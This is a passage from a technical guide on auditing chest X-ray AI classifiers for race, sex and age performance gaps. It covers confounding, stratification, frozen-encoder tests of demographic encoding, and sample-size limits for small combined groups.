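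A test set balanced for one comparison may also be unsuitable for another. For No Finding, men and women both had an AUROC of 0.87 on the original CheXpert test set. On the balanced set, men had 0.89 and women 0.87. Glocker and colleagues had matched age and prevalence across races, not across sexes, so this gap is poor evidence that the network works better for men. An audit by sex needs a separate test set with age and prevalence matched between men and women.

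### Swapping the training sets

Resampling changes the test patients but not the network. Glocker and colleagues also changed the network and kept the test patients, by testing each hospital's images on a network trained at the other hospital. The table again gives the FPR for Black patients minus the FPR for White patients.

| Test images and label | Network trained on CheXpert | Network trained on MIMIC-CXR |
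|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, No Finding | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| MIMIC-CXR, No Finding | +0.06 | +0.06 |
| CheXpert, pleural effusion | −0.05 | −0.03 |
| MIMIC-CXR, pleural effusion | −0.08 | −0.07 |

The size of the gap varied much more with the test images than with the training images. For No Finding, the network trained on CheXpert had a gap of 3 percentage points on CheXpert images but 6 on MIMIC-CXR images. The network trained on MIMIC-CXR had the same 6-point gap on those images, even though the two training sets are quite different. No Finding applies to 9% of images in CheXpert and 31% in MIMIC-CXR, and Black patients account for 7% and 19% of images, respectively. If a peculiarity of one training set had caused the gap, the network should have shown the same gap on the other hospital's images.

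The swap does not fully rule out the training data as a cause, because the two hospitals share the most important patterns. At both, Black patients are younger, have fewer effusions and more often carry the label No Finding. A network trained on either hospital's data could learn to predict less disease in Black patients, or in people who look young. A more decisive experiment would train a network on data in which age and disease were unrelated to race, then test it on the ordinary CheXpert images.

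Lotfinia and colleagues trained some of their encoders on racially balanced data, but they fitted every classifier's final step on the ordinary training images. The median race gap in FPR within hospitals was 0.096 for the encoders trained on balanced data and 0.089 for those trained on the usual mix. Racial imbalance in the encoder's training data therefore doesn't seem to explain the gap, but the final step could still have learned an association between race and disease.

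### Comparing patients within one hospital

The other common remedy is stratification, in which the auditor divides the test set into strata, such as age bands, computes the gap between groups within each stratum, and averages the gaps. Lotfinia and colleagues did this by hospital, radiograph view and age band for their 117 classifiers, and tested the average gap by resampling patients.

The hospital made the greatest difference. The race gap in AUROC was significant in 40 of the 117 classifiers when patients from all hospitals were pooled, but in none within CheXpert or within MIMIC-CXR. This is because the two hospitals supply the race groups in very different proportions. About three quarters of the Black test patients and all of the Hispanic ones come from MIMIC-CXR, while about three quarters of the Asian patients come from CheXpert. Comparing Asian and Hispanic patients in the pooled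 data therefore largely compares patients from Stanford (CheXpert) with patients from Boston (MIMIC-CXR). One pneumothorax classifier, for example, had an FPR of 0.34 for Asian patients and 0.11 for Hispanic patients in the pooled data.

Part of the drop from 40 to zero may be due to smaller samples. The median AUROC gap was similar in the pooled data (0.059) and in MIMIC-CXR alone (0.060), but the gap expected by chance was 0.035 in the pooled data and 0.046 in the smaller MIMIC-CXR set. The result on CheXpert is clearer because the median gap there was close to the value expected by chance.

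The median race gap in FPR was 0.210 on the pooled data and 0.092 when averaged over the two hospitals, so more than half of it came from pooling the hospitals. The remaining gap was still well above the 0.035 expected by chance, and it was significant in 114 classifiers. An audit that combines CheXpert with another collection should report each hospital separately.

### Age bands and insurance

The race gaps in FPR remained after stratifying by hospital and age, and were significant in 103 classifiers. Among MIMIC-CXR patients under 40, Hispanic patients had a median FPR of 0.13 and a median sensitivity of 0.50, compared with 0.28 and 0.70 for White patients. Age differences within this band could contribute a little to these gaps but are unlikely to explain their full size.

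Comparing patients by insurance partly compares them by age, because patients over 60 account for 81% of the images of people on Medicare, against 28% for Medicaid and 32% for private insurance. Within hospitals, the AUROC gap between insurance groups was significant in 59 of the 117 classifiers and the FPR gap in 116. Within age bands, the AUROC gap was significant in none and the FPR gap in 18.

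The median FPR gap shrank less than you would expect from these counts, from 0.089 to 0.063. But the gap expected by chance rose from 0.020 to 0.054, so the observed gap fell from more than four times the chance value to barely above it. Most of the original insurance gap was probably due to age. The evidence for AUROC is weaker because the median critical value within age bands was 0.107, so the test could have missed quite large gaps.

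### Radiograph view and treatment

The direction of the X-ray beam can also affect the comparison. *Optimising Chest X-Rays for Image Analysis by Identifying and Removing Confounding Factors* (2022) explains that the heart looks larger when the beam enters from the front (an anteroposterior image) than when it enters from the back (a posteroanterior image). If one group has more anteroposterior images, a classifier that does not account for the view may wrongly report an enlarged heart more often in that group.

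Lotfinia and colleagues cite Lotter (2024), who chose a separate decision threshold for each view and thereby reduced the difference in underdiagnosis between race groups. This remedy is attractive because a hospital can apply it without using a patient's race, but it can only reduce the part of a gap that comes from the view. In Lotfinia and colleagues' data, the race gap in FPR was still significant in 102 classifiers when they compared patients within the same hospital and view.

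View also partly reflects how ill the patient is, since staff usually take anteroposterior images of people who cannot stand. If one group tends to reach hospital later and sicker, comparing its patients only with others X-rayed in bed removes some of the effects of that delay from the audit.

The standard list of variables is too short because treatment can also be a confounder, as chest drains show. *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022) found that pneumothorax classifiers performed better on images with drains in both CheXpert and ChestX-ray14. In one comparison, the AUROC was 0.85 with drains and 0.77 without. *Slicing Through Bias* then tested whether drains could explain the gap between men and women on CheXpert. Among patients with a pneumothorax, about half of each sex had a drain. Among patients without one, 23.0% of men and 14.7% of women had a drain. A classifier that treats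 a drain as a sign of pneumothorax will therefore give high scores to more of the men without a pneumothorax, which lowers the AUROC for men.

The AUROC gap between the sexes was significant in the original test data (p < 0.001), but not after the researchers equalised the share of men and women with drains (p > 0.1). This also fits Weng and colleagues' finding that networks detected pneumothorax better in women on CheXpert. The experiment used only 972 CheXpert images with drain labels, some of them from non-experts, so a smaller gap could remain. An auditor who adjusted only for age and view would have missed the most likely cause, the unequal share of men and women with drains.

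### The cost of fine strata

Each extra variable divides the patients into smaller groups. Two hospitals, two views and four age bands make 16 strata, and the CheXpert test data contain only 515 Black patients, spread across eight of them. The median critical value for the race gap in AUROC rose from 0.066 with strata for hospital alone to 0.099 with hospital and view, and to 0.143 with all three variables. A classifier with an AUROC of 0.90 in one group and 0.80 in another, a gap of 0.10, would probably pass the test with all three variables.

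The test also becomes less reliable as the strata get finer. With all three variables, typically only 258 of the 1,000 redrawn samples were usable, because in the rest, at least one group in a stratum had no images with the finding or none without it. The lack of significant AUROC gaps in the finest strata therefore adds little evidence beyond the results within each hospital.

Weighting is often cheaper. Suppose 40% of a group's images come from patients over 60 and the auditor wants to match another group in which the share is 60%. Each older patient's image gets a weight of 0.60/0.40 = 1.5, and each younger patient's image a weight of 0.40/0.60 = 0.67. Unequal weights reduce precision, and for an error rate the reduction is roughly equivalent to keeping this share of the images:

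1 / (0.60²/0.40 + 0.40²/0.60) = 0.86

The auditor loses the equivalent of 14% of the group's images but still gets a single estimate for the whole group. Because that estimate is an average, it can hide a gap confined to one age band. With several variables, some weights become very large and a few patients can determine the result. It is best to adjust for one variable at a time, then for the two or three that changed the gap most, and to report the critical value each time.

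### Must confounding and label quality come first?

Bernhardt and colleagues argue that an audit of this kind can't show that the algorithm underdiagnoses a group unless the auditors know the biases in the data, or at least state their assumptions about them. They separate three ways groups can differ. In population shift, the groups have different characteristics, such as age. In prevalence shift, they have different rates of disease. In annotation shift, radiologists or labelling software apply the labels differently to different groups.

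Annotation shift requires a different remedy from population and prevalence shift. Under population and prevalence shift, the same appearance can still mean the same disease in every group, so resampling, reweighting or changing the threshold can correct the gap. Under annotation shift, the same shadow can be labeled "effusion" in one group but not in another. The most effective remedy, and perhaps the only one, is then to have experts relabel the images.

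CheXpert is a good example of population and prevalence shift. Among women over 40, 7% of White patients' images, 9% of Asian patients' and 9% of Black patients' are labelled No Finding. Among women under 40, the figures are 15%, 14% and 21%. The race groups hardly differ among older women, so comparing all women by race mixes the effect of age with a racial difference found mainly in younger women.

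Seyyed-Kalantari's team answered both this letter and Mukherjee and colleagues' letter on confounding. Lee (2022) reports in *Diagnosis*, a news article in *The Pathologist*, that the team agreed with several points, including those on prevalence shift, the difficulty of training on biased data and the use of language software to assign the No Finding label. The team maintained that the datasets contain biases and that developers must address them before hospitals use the algorithms.

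The two teams therefore disagree less than their exchange might suggest. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had defined bias as a difference in performance between groups, whatever the cause, so a gap that comes entirely from age still counts. Bernhardt and colleagues want to attribute bias to the algorithm only when the cause of a gap is known. They are right that choosing a remedy requires knowing the cause, but a hospital can decide that too many sick patients are going undetected before it knows why.

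An adjusted comparison can also hide a disadvantage that patients face. In the age example, balancing reduces the race gap to zero, but hospitals don't treat age-balanced populations, so the classifier in use would still label 23% of sick Black patients and 20% of sick White patients as healthy. Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge the argument that the consequences for patients could be equally harmful whatever the cause.

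The objection is strongest when the variable is itself a result of unequal treatment. Severity and prevalence among hospital patients can be, if some people find it harder to see a doctor early, but age is not. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) recommends that auditors state their causal assumptions before controlling for confounders, and warns that both ordinary group comparisons and some adjusted ones may be invalid when the data are a biased selection of patients. CheXpert includes only people for whom a doctor at one hospital ordered an X-ray. If doctors order them less readily for some groups, the patients in those groups will be sicker than average, and weighting by age won't correct for that.

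Auditors should therefore report the unadjusted gap first, because it best describes what would happen to patients like those in the test set. They should report the adjusted gap beside it, as evidence about the cause. If adjusting for age removes a race gap, the developer should look for a way to detect more disease in young patients of every race. If the gap remains, radiologists should next relabel a sample of images from each group, without seeing the original report or the patient's race. Glocker and colleagues single out label errors because resampling cannot correct them.

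### Are older patients harder to classify?

Age confounds comparisons by race, but it is also a protected attribute. More than half of Lotfinia and colleagues' classifiers had a significant age gap in AUROC within hospitals. Where the older group does worse, one explanation is that the task is harder for that group.

Older patients more often have several conditions at once, along with scars and other lasting changes that can resemble new disease. In the normal model from the section on error rates, images with and without an effusion have average scores 1.59 standard deviations apart, and the AUROC is 0.87. If old scars raise the scores of older patients without an effusion by 0.3 standard deviations, the AUROC for that group drops to 0.82. More training data might not help much if images with and without the disease really look alike.

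*Slicing Through Bias* lists task difficulty as one possible cause of performance gaps, along with too few training examples, noisier images or labels, and reliance on misleading features such as drains. A lack of examples is unlikely to explain the gap for older patients on CheXpert, since more than half of the images come from people over 60. Less accurate labels are a more plausible cause, because Zhang and colleagues found that No Finding labels were least accurate for patients over 80, though in a different dataset, MIMIC-CXR. Radiologists disagreed slightly more about CheXpert patients over 70 than about younger ones, which is consistent with a harder task, but the difference is too small to explain a large gap.

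On ChestX-ray14, the *CLARiTy* classifier had its lowest AUROC in patients under 40 rather than in older patients, so how hard an X-ray is to classify probably depends on the finding and the hospital as well as on age.

An auditor can test whether older patients' X-rays are harder to read by comparing the classifier with radiologists on the same newly labelled images. If both do worse on older patients by a similar amount, the task is probably harder. If only the classifier does worse, it has a problem for the developer to fix. The auditor can also match older and younger patients on view, drains and number of other findings, and see whether the gap narrows. The audit report should include the gap even if difficulty explains all of it, because doctors need to know that the classifier's scores are less informative for older patients.

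## Testing whether the model encodes race and sex

After Glocker and colleagues balanced the CheXpert test set for age and prevalence, their network still missed more effusions in Black patients than in White patients. This may be because the network detects signs of race in the image and lowers the effusion score because of them. To test this, an auditor must check whether the encoder's output contains information about race and whether the score depends on that information.

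### Recognising race from an X-ray

Gichoya and colleagues trained a ResNet-34 network to predict self-reported race from CheXpert images. Its AUROC was 0.98 for distinguishing each group (Asian, Black and White patients) from the other two. Networks trained on X-rays from Boston or Atlanta still reached 0.95 to 0.97 on CheXpert, so the result does not depend on features specific to Stanford's images. Radiologists are not known to be able to identify race from chest X-rays.

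The team then looked for something else in the data that could give race away.

| Possible source of the signal | What the team tried | AUROC for race |
|---|---|---|
| Body size | Predicting race from body mass index alone (CheXpert) | 0.55 |
| Disease | Predicting race from the disease labels alone (CheXpert) | 0.52–0.57 |
| Bone density | Dimming the brightest pixels, where bone appears (CheXpert) | 0.945 for Black patients |
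| Age, sex, disease and body size together | Predicting race from these without the image (Atlanta) | 0.64–0.65 |

In their 2021 preprint, Banerjee and colleagues also could not tie the race signal to one part of the image. A network given MIMIC-CXR images with any one ninth removed had an AUROC of about 0.91 for telling White patients from others. When given only one ninth, a network had an AUROC of 0.87 or 0.88 for pieces from the top of the image, 0.81 or 0.82 for the middle, and 0.60 to 0.75 for the bottom. Networks also recognised race in images filtered so heavily that the team's radiologists could not tell they were X-rays.

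These experiments show that none of the candidates is the whole explanation, but each could still be part of it. The team could not check whether dimming had removed all the information about bone. On MIMIC-CXR, the AUROC for Black patients fell to 0.75 when the team trained on data with an equal distribution of diseases, although a smaller training set could also have contributed to the drop.

*Acquisition parameters influence AI recognition of race in chest x-rays* (2024) reports that the settings used to take and process X-rays affect a model's predictions of race. Gichoya and colleagues had thought this an unlikely source of the signal, because all patients in CheXpert had their X-rays at the same place by the same procedures. Burns, Zaiman and colleagues (2023), in *Ability of artificial intelligence to identify self-reported race in chest x-ray*, tested whether the signal lies in the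 shades of grey by discarding the image's structure and keeping only a count of the pixels of each shade. For heart ultrasound, *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* found that networks predicted age and sex well but race poorly, and apparently only through known confounders.

The source matters for the remedy. A hospital can standardise its exposure settings, but it can't do anything about differences in patients' bodies.

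### The frozen-encoder test

A network trained to recognise race is weak evidence that a disease classifier encodes race, because detecting disease may not require learning the same signs. The common test therefore starts from the disease classifier.

1. Freeze the encoder, so that further training cannot change it.
2. Remove the final layer that predicts disease.
3. Train a new final layer to predict race from the encoder's output, using the training images.
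4. Measure the AUROC for race on the test patients.

Banerjee and colleagues tested whether a disease classifier for MIMIC-CXR encodes race and got an AUROC of 0.80 for Asian, 0.86 for Black and 0.84 for White patients. They concluded that networks are likely to learn cues related to race and "incorporate these cues in their decision making".

Glocker and colleagues ran the same test on CheXpert but added encoders that could not have learned any link between race and disease.

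| Encoder | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on disease, all patients | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.78 |
| Trained on disease, White patients only | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Trained on everyday photographs (ImageNet) | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.78 |
| Random weights, no training | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

The ImageNet encoder was not trained on X-rays, yet the new layer could predict race equally well from its output and from the disease encoder's. An encoder that captures enough detail will preserve many features of an image, and the new layer learns which of them correlate with race. The results for sex were similar, with an AUROC above 0.90 for both encoders.

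Auditors often leave out comparisons with networks that weren't trained on disease. Mottez and colleagues report AUROCs of 0.93 for sex, 0.82 for age and 0.77 for race from the features of their disease classifier, and conclude that it encodes demographic information. It does, but Glocker and colleagues got about the same figures for sex and race from an encoder trained on photographs, so these results are no evidence that the classifier learned anything about either from training on disease.

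### Why readable information may go unused

Glocker and colleagues explain the problem with coloured shapes. Suppose an encoder represents each shape with two numbers, and a final layer has to separate blue from orange. If the first number depends only on colour and the second only on shape, the layer can ignore the second, so its decisions don't depend on shape. If every cross is blue and every circle is orange, sorting by colour also sorts by shape, and the two tasks are inseparable. In an intermediate case, each task needs both numbers but combines them differently.

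The same can happen with X-rays. In this invented example, the effusion score is the sum of the two numbers, and a new layer predicts the patient's group from the first number minus the second.

| Image | First number | Second number | Effusion score | Group score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, group A | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Effusion, group B | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| No effusion, group A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
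| No effusion, group B | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

The new layer identifies the group perfectly, so the frozen-encoder test gives an AUROC of 1, but the effusion score is the same for both groups. If the effusion layer had given the second number a weight of 0.8 instead of 1, group A's scores would be 2.8 and 1.0, and group B's would be 2.6 and 0.8. Every patient in group B would score 0.2 lower than a comparable patient in group A, and the frozen-encoder test would still give 1.

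A high AUROC on the test is therefore necessary for concluding that the classifier uses race, but even a very high one isn't sufficient. An AUROC near 0.5 would be reassuring, because a final layer can't use information that its input lacks.

The encoder's output contains far more information about race than would be needed to produce the race gap in CheXpert error rates for pleural effusion. That gap corresponds to a shift of about 0.19 standard deviations in the scores. If the scores are normally distributed, a shift of that size means they could be used to distinguish Black from White patients with an AUROC of only 0.55. The AUROC of 0.78 for predicting race from the encoder's output requires a separation of about 1.1 standard deviations. The test does not measure how much of the encoder's information about race reaches the effusion score.

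### Training on disease, race and sex together

Glocker and colleagues therefore ran two more tests. In the first, they trained one DenseNet-121 with separate final layers for disease, race and sex. They reasoned that if race helped to predict disease, a network that had to learn both should detect disease better.

Training the network jointly to predict disease, race and sex did not improve its disease classification. On CheXpert, the jointly trained network's AUROC was 0.86 for both No Finding and pleural effusion, compared with 0.87 for the ordinary network. Race and sex were harder to predict from the ordinary encoder than from the jointly trained one, with AUROC about 0.17 lower for race and 0.07 lower for sex. This counts against the explanation that the race labels added nothing because the ordinary network already recognised race, since race should then have been about equally predictable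 from both encoders.

This reply shows that the ordinary network encodes race less strongly, but the network may still use race. AUROC within groups is also a poor measure here because it does not change when all of one group's scores shift by the same amount. The paper's error rates at the shared threshold are more informative. The table gives the differences between groups, calculated from the rounded results.

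| | Ordinary network | Jointly trained network |
|---|---|---|
| CheXpert, No Finding, FPR, women minus men | 0.00 | +0.05 |
| CheXpert, No Finding, FPR, Black minus White | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| CheXpert, effusion, sensitivity, Black minus White | −0.06 | −0.08 |
| MIMIC-CXR, No Finding, FPR, Black minus White | +0.06 | +0.09 |
| MIMIC-CXR, effusion, sensitivity, Black minus White | −0.05 | −0.12 |

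Four of the five gaps widened when the network had to learn race and sex explicitly, and a sex gap in FPR appeared on CheXpert where there had been none. Retraining alone can shift a network's error rates, so comparing one network of each kind provides only weak evidence. But these results fit poorly with the paper's suggestion that race and sex are irrelevant to the disease predictions.

### Inspecting the main directions of variation

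The other test uses principal component analysis, which needs no new training, to find the directions in which the encoder's 1,024 numbers vary most from image to image. In an encoder trained on disease, the first few directions should mostly separate sick from healthy patients. If they also separate patients by race, the encoder's representations of disease and race are entangled.

Glocker and colleagues plotted the first four directions for 1,000 samples from each racial group, drawn from the balanced test set. In the ordinary network, the first direction separated images by disease, and the plots showed no obvious pattern by race or sex. Younger patients clustered near the No Finding images, as expected, since they are more often healthy. In the jointly trained network, the first direction mainly separated men from women, the second separated images by disease, and the third and fourth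 separated them by race. The team took this to suggest that the three tasks are largely unrelated. However, the method always produces perpendicular directions, so finding disease and race on different ones is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it appears.

They also compared the groups with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which tests for any difference between two distributions. On the ordinary network's first direction, the only significant difference was between Asian and Black patients (p = 0.019). On its second, which also carries some information about disease, Black patients differed from both other groups. Black patients' effusion scores also differed from those of both other groups (p < 0.001 for both), even though the test set was balanced for age and prevalence.

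I think the difference in effusion scores is the most important of these results, because a patient's care depends on the score rather than the directions behind it. The difference is consistent with the gap in error rates but doesn't explain it. Smaller effusions in Black patients would also produce lower scores, even if the network didn't recognize race. Glocker and colleagues concluded that they had no strong evidence that the network used race, and that their methods could miss a weak association.

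### A foundation model with larger gaps

Many developers now build on a foundation model, an encoder that others have pretrained on a very large dataset for use in many tasks. In *Risk of Bias in Chest Radiography Deep Learning Foundation Models*, Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) examined one pretrained on more than 800,000 chest X-rays, over 700,000 of them reportedly from India. They compared it with the DenseNet-121 from their first study, using the same 127,118 CheXpert images.

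Comparing men with women and each pair of racial groups along each of the first three directions of variation gave 12 tests per model. Ten showed a significant difference for the foundation model and four for the DenseNet. Repeating the analysis with one image per patient did not change the conclusion.

They then trained three classifiers on the foundation model's output and measured Youden's *J* in each group on a balanced test set. For No Finding, *J* was 6.8 to 7.8% lower for women than each classifier's average over all groups. For pleural effusion, it was 10.7 to 11.6% lower for Black patients. These are relative drops in *J*, not in AUROC, so an 11% drop from an average of 0.50 would give 0.445. The DenseNet's rounded results in the first study imply corresponding drops of only about 3% and 5%.

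The model whose features differed more visibly between groups also had larger gaps in performance. That fits the idea that encoding race and sex leads to unfairness, but comparing these two models can't establish it, because they differed in other ways too. The foundation model had learned from different patients, its classifiers were worse overall, and its encoder stayed frozen while the DenseNet's had adapted to CheXpert. Nobody outside the company could have tested whether adapting the foundation model would help, because its developers provide only its output, not its weights.

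### Do models that encode more have larger gaps?

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained many DenseNet-121 networks on MIMIC-CXR with varying settings and ran the frozen-encoder test on each. They also measured each model's gap in missed disease between two groups, such as Black and White patients. This is the gap in FPR for No Finding and in the share of cases missed for the other labels. They report the correlations between a model's AUROC for predicting the attribute and the size of its gap.

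| Label | Attribute | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| No Finding | Age | 0.82 |
| No Finding | Sex and race combined | 0.81 |
| Cardiomegaly | Age | 0.81 |
| Pleural effusion | Race | 0.71 |
| Pneumothorax | Sex | 0.59 |

This is much better evidence than a single frozen-encoder test. All the networks were tested on the same patients, so differences in the patients' age or health can't explain why one network had a larger gap than another. But Yang and colleagues accept that a model can encode an attribute without using it, and a correlation doesn't rule that out. The training settings could have affected both the encoding and the gap. For example, if a network learns more detail of every kind, race will also be easier to predict from its features.

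Even if the networks did use the attribute, they may not have been wrong to do so. For No Finding, Yang and colleagues found that networks with smaller gaps in error rates had larger gaps in calibration error, with a correlation of −0.85 for age and −0.64 for race. This is the conflict that Kleinberg and colleagues proved, and it probably explains some of the correlation for age, because young patients are healthy more often. Using race is harder to defend, because race has at most an indirect connection with disease, for example through income, and that connection can differ from place to place.

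### Results on newer encoders

Studies from 2025 and 2026 mostly find a weaker connection between how strongly a model encodes race or sex and how large its performance gaps are. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* used MIMIC-CXR to test classifiers built on different layers of RAD-DINO. Race could be predicted with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.88 from classifiers that used early layers, and 0.95 from those that used late layers. Yet some of the largest performance gaps were in the classifiers that used early layers.

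*The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026) trained classifiers on MIMIC-CXR and tested them on CheXpert. Blacking out everything except the lungs lowered the AUROC for predicting race from 0.623 to 0.566 and the overall diagnostic AUROC from 0.742 to 0.696, but the average race gap in diagnostic AUROC stayed at about 0.08. Cropping the image to the lungs lowered the race AUROC less, to 0.593, but narrowed the gap slightly, to 0.068.

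Neither result contradicts Yang and colleagues, because both studies measured gaps in AUROC and not in error rates.

Lotfinia and colleagues pretrained some encoders on X-rays paired with reports from which they had removed demographic terms, and others on reports to which they had added a sentence naming the patient's race, sex and age band. Both kinds of encoder showed significant race gaps in FPR within a hospital, but none in AUROC, so a developer can't count on removing the FPR gap by deleting race from the reports. The gap also appeared with their untrained encoder, but this doesn't show that a gap can arise without the model encoding race, because Glocker and colleagues could predict race using a network with random weights.

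There is some evidence that classifiers use the age information they encode. Askari and Golnari (2026), in *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, found that erasing the demographic information a linear layer could read from CheXpert features reduced the age gaps in underdiagnosis.

The type of new layer also affects the result. *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* tested models trained on images and text together. A small network with a hidden layer could predict race from their features, but for some models a single linear layer could not. Information that only the small network can extract is less of a concern if the product's own final layer is linear.

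### Changing race and nothing else

The most direct way to test whether a classifier uses race would be to change only the signs of race in an X-ray and see whether the score changes. *AI Alignment in Medical Imaging* attempts this with a generative model that learns to separate signs of race from the rest of an X-ray, then redraws the image as it might look for a patient of another race. A paired statistical test checks whether the classifier's predictions depend on the change.

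The method flagged 96.3% of strongly biased classifiers on CheXpert and 15.3% of the least biased ones. The second figure is about three times what one would want from a test at the 5% significance level. These figures are not a fully independent check of the method, because the researchers used their own generative model to decide which classifiers counted as biased.

For pleural effusion, every classifier fell in the more biased range on both CheXpert and MIMIC-CXR. Effusion is also where Glocker and colleagues' race gap remained after balancing. But Black patients in both datasets have fewer effusions, so a generative model trained on those images might make an effusion fainter when it redraws a White patient's X-ray as a Black patient's. Radiologists would need to compare the original and redrawn images, without knowing which is which, before anyone relies on the result.

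### Using the test in an audit

A frozen-encoder test takes little compute because it trains only one layer. The auditor should run it on the disease encoder, an encoder trained only on photographs, and one with random weights, using the same kind of final layer as the product. If race is much easier to predict from the disease encoder than from the other two, training on X-rays has probably strengthened the race signal, and the developer should look for the reason.

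The test can also help a developer choose between versions of a classifier. When Yang and colleagues tested their networks on other datasets, including CheXpert, the networks that encoded the least demographic information had smaller fairness gaps on average than those chosen for having the smallest gap on MIMIC-CXR.

This test can't replace measuring sensitivity and FPR in each group. No value of the race AUROC shows that a classifier is unfair, and an ImageNet encoder would exceed most limits an auditor might set. Auditors of commercial products often can't run the test because the company supplies scores but not the encoder. They can still compare the scores of Black and White patients who have the same label and similar ages, which is closer to what a hospital needs to know.

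## Auditing combined groups and groups nobody has labelled

An audit that checks sex, age and race separately can find no gap and still miss a group that the classifier serves badly. Black women over 80, for example, belong to three of the audited groups but make up a small part of each. Other groups, such as patients with pacemakers, have no column in the demographic files.

### How a combined group can disappear

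Suppose a test set has 100 images with a pleural effusion from each of four combined groups, and the classifier has these sensitivities.

| | Men | Women | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Black | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Both races | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The classifier's sensitivity for effusion is 0.80 in men, women, White patients and Black patients, but it is 0.75 in Black women and 0.85 in White women.

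Differences rarely cancel this exactly. More often, the result for a large group masks a different result for a small one. In the test set of Glocker and colleagues, for example, only 8% of the images of women are of Black women.

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues found that patients in two underdiagnosed groups often had a higher underdiagnosis rate than patients in only one. Among women in CheXpert, those aged 20 to 40 had the highest rate. But the smallest combined groups did not consistently do worst, so an auditor can't infer a combined group's results from those of the single groups.

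Classifiers show sizeable gaps between combined groups on CheXpert. *Improving Performance, Robustness, and Fairness of Radiographic AI Models* tested an ordinary classifier, trained on MIMIC-CXR, on 20,531 CheXpert images. The AUROC gap, averaged over findings, was 0.051 across eight groups defined by sex and race or ethnicity, and 0.114 across eight groups defined by sex and age. The corresponding gaps in underdiagnosis rate were 0.123 and 0.434. Sun and colleagues trained classifiers on CheXpert itself and found an average AUROC gap of 0.060 across eight combinations of sex, age and race. Some of that gap is probably due to chance, which alone would produce a gap of about 0.03 for No Finding across eight equal groups in a test set of similar size.

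None of these gaps shows that the combination itself matters. A classifier that does worse in older patients of both sexes will also have a large gap across sex and age groups. To separate the two, the auditor can compare the sex difference in one race with the sex difference in the other:

(Black women − Black men) − (White women − White men)

In the example, this is (0.75 − 0.85) − (0.85 − 0.75) = −0.20. A result of zero would mean the effects of race and sex are additive. The estimate includes the sampling error of all four groups, so its standard error is about 1.4 times that of a difference between two groups of the same size.

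### Counting Black women over 80

Glocker and colleagues' test set contains 38,240 images, but few of them show Black women over 80.

| Images | Number |
|---|---|
| Black patients | 2,746 |
| Black women | 1,348 |
| Black women over 80 | About 100 |
| With a pleural effusion | About 33 |
| Labelled No Finding | About 9 |

The last three numbers are estimates. The mean patient age across Black patients' images is 57, with a standard deviation of 16, so if ages are roughly normally distributed and similar for both sexes, 7.5% of the images come from patients over 80. The effusion estimate uses the 33% prevalence for all Black patients. The No Finding estimate uses the 9% that Bernhardt and colleagues reported for Black women over 40, which is probably too high for women over 80. At about three images per patient, the 100 images come from perhaps 35 women.

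If the AUROC for effusion in this group were 0.86, Hanley and McNeil's formula would give a standard error of 0.044. Increasing that error by 18% to account for repeated images gives a 95% interval from 0.76 to 0.96, which includes both an excellent classifier and a much worse one. For No Finding, the interval would be nearly twice as wide, and for fractures the group would have only two or three positive images.

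Using more of CheXpert for testing would help only a little, because the whole sample, including the training images, has 4,569 images of Black women. By the same reasoning, about 360 of them show women over 80, and about 120 of those show an effusion.

### A minimum size for reporting an AUROC

Published minimum group sizes are low. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues omitted groups with 15 or fewer members from their error rates, but estimating an AUROC requires larger groups. In a group of 16 images, five of them with an effusion, the standard error of the AUROC could be as high as 0.15.

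A better minimum is based on the precision the audit needs. It is easy to calculate from the cautious upper limit that Lotfinia and colleagues use for the squared standard error, which is *A*(1 − *A*) divided by the smaller of the two counts. The table assumes an AUROC of 0.87, one image per patient, and at least as many patients without the finding as with it.

| Patients with the finding | Largest 95% margin of error |
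|---|---|
| 10 | ±0.21 |
| 20 | ±0.15 |
| 50 | ±0.09 |
| 100 | ±0.07 |
| 200 | ±0.05 |

A reasonable minimum is 50 patients, not images, with the finding and 50 without it. This keeps the AUROC's margin of error below 0.10 for a fairly good classifier, which is enough to notice a serious failure but not to rule out a moderate gap. The same minimum is reasonable for sensitivity, since 50 patients with the finding give a margin of about 0.11 at a sensitivity of 0.80.

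Black women over 80 fall below this minimum for every finding. The auditor should still list the group and give its raw counts, such as "9 of 33 effusions missed", without an AUROC. Widening the age band is usually the best way to get a usable estimate. For example, widening it to all Black women over 60 gives about 570 test images by the same calculation, nearly 190 with an effusion. Merging races instead would prevent the comparison the auditor set out to make.

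### A vision-language model compared with radiologists

Yang and colleagues' 2025 audit examined combined groups in CheXzero, a vision-language model. This newer kind of model learns from images paired with text. CheXzero's developers trained it on MIMIC-CXR images and reports without disease labels. To detect pneumonia, it compares an X-ray with the sentences "The patient has pneumonia" and "The patient has no pneumonia" and measures which fits better.

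The audit used CheXpert, MIMIC-CXR, ChestX-ray14, PadChest from Spain and VinDr-CXR from Vietnam. It compared two groups by the share of cases missed for diseases, and by the false positive rate for No Finding. The results from the two American hospitals that recorded race measure different things.

| | CheXpert | MIMIC-CXR |
|---|---|---|
| Images | 666 | 357,167 |
| Source of the labels | Radiologists reading the images | A program reading the reports |
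| Main measure | Share of disease missed | Error rates for No Finding |
| Task for the radiologists | Detecting disease | Guessing sex, age and race on 480 images |

On CheXpert, the model had an AUROC of 0.938 for pleural effusion, 0.919 for lung opacity and 0.917 for enlarged cardiomediastinum (a widening of the central part of the chest). Its accuracy was similar to or better than that of three board-certified radiologists. But for all three findings, its gaps between groups in missed disease were larger than the radiologists' average gaps. The groups compared were women and men, patients over 80 and those aged 18 to 40, Black and White patients, and Black women and White men. The model's gaps exceeded the radiologists' by an especially large amount for combined groups.

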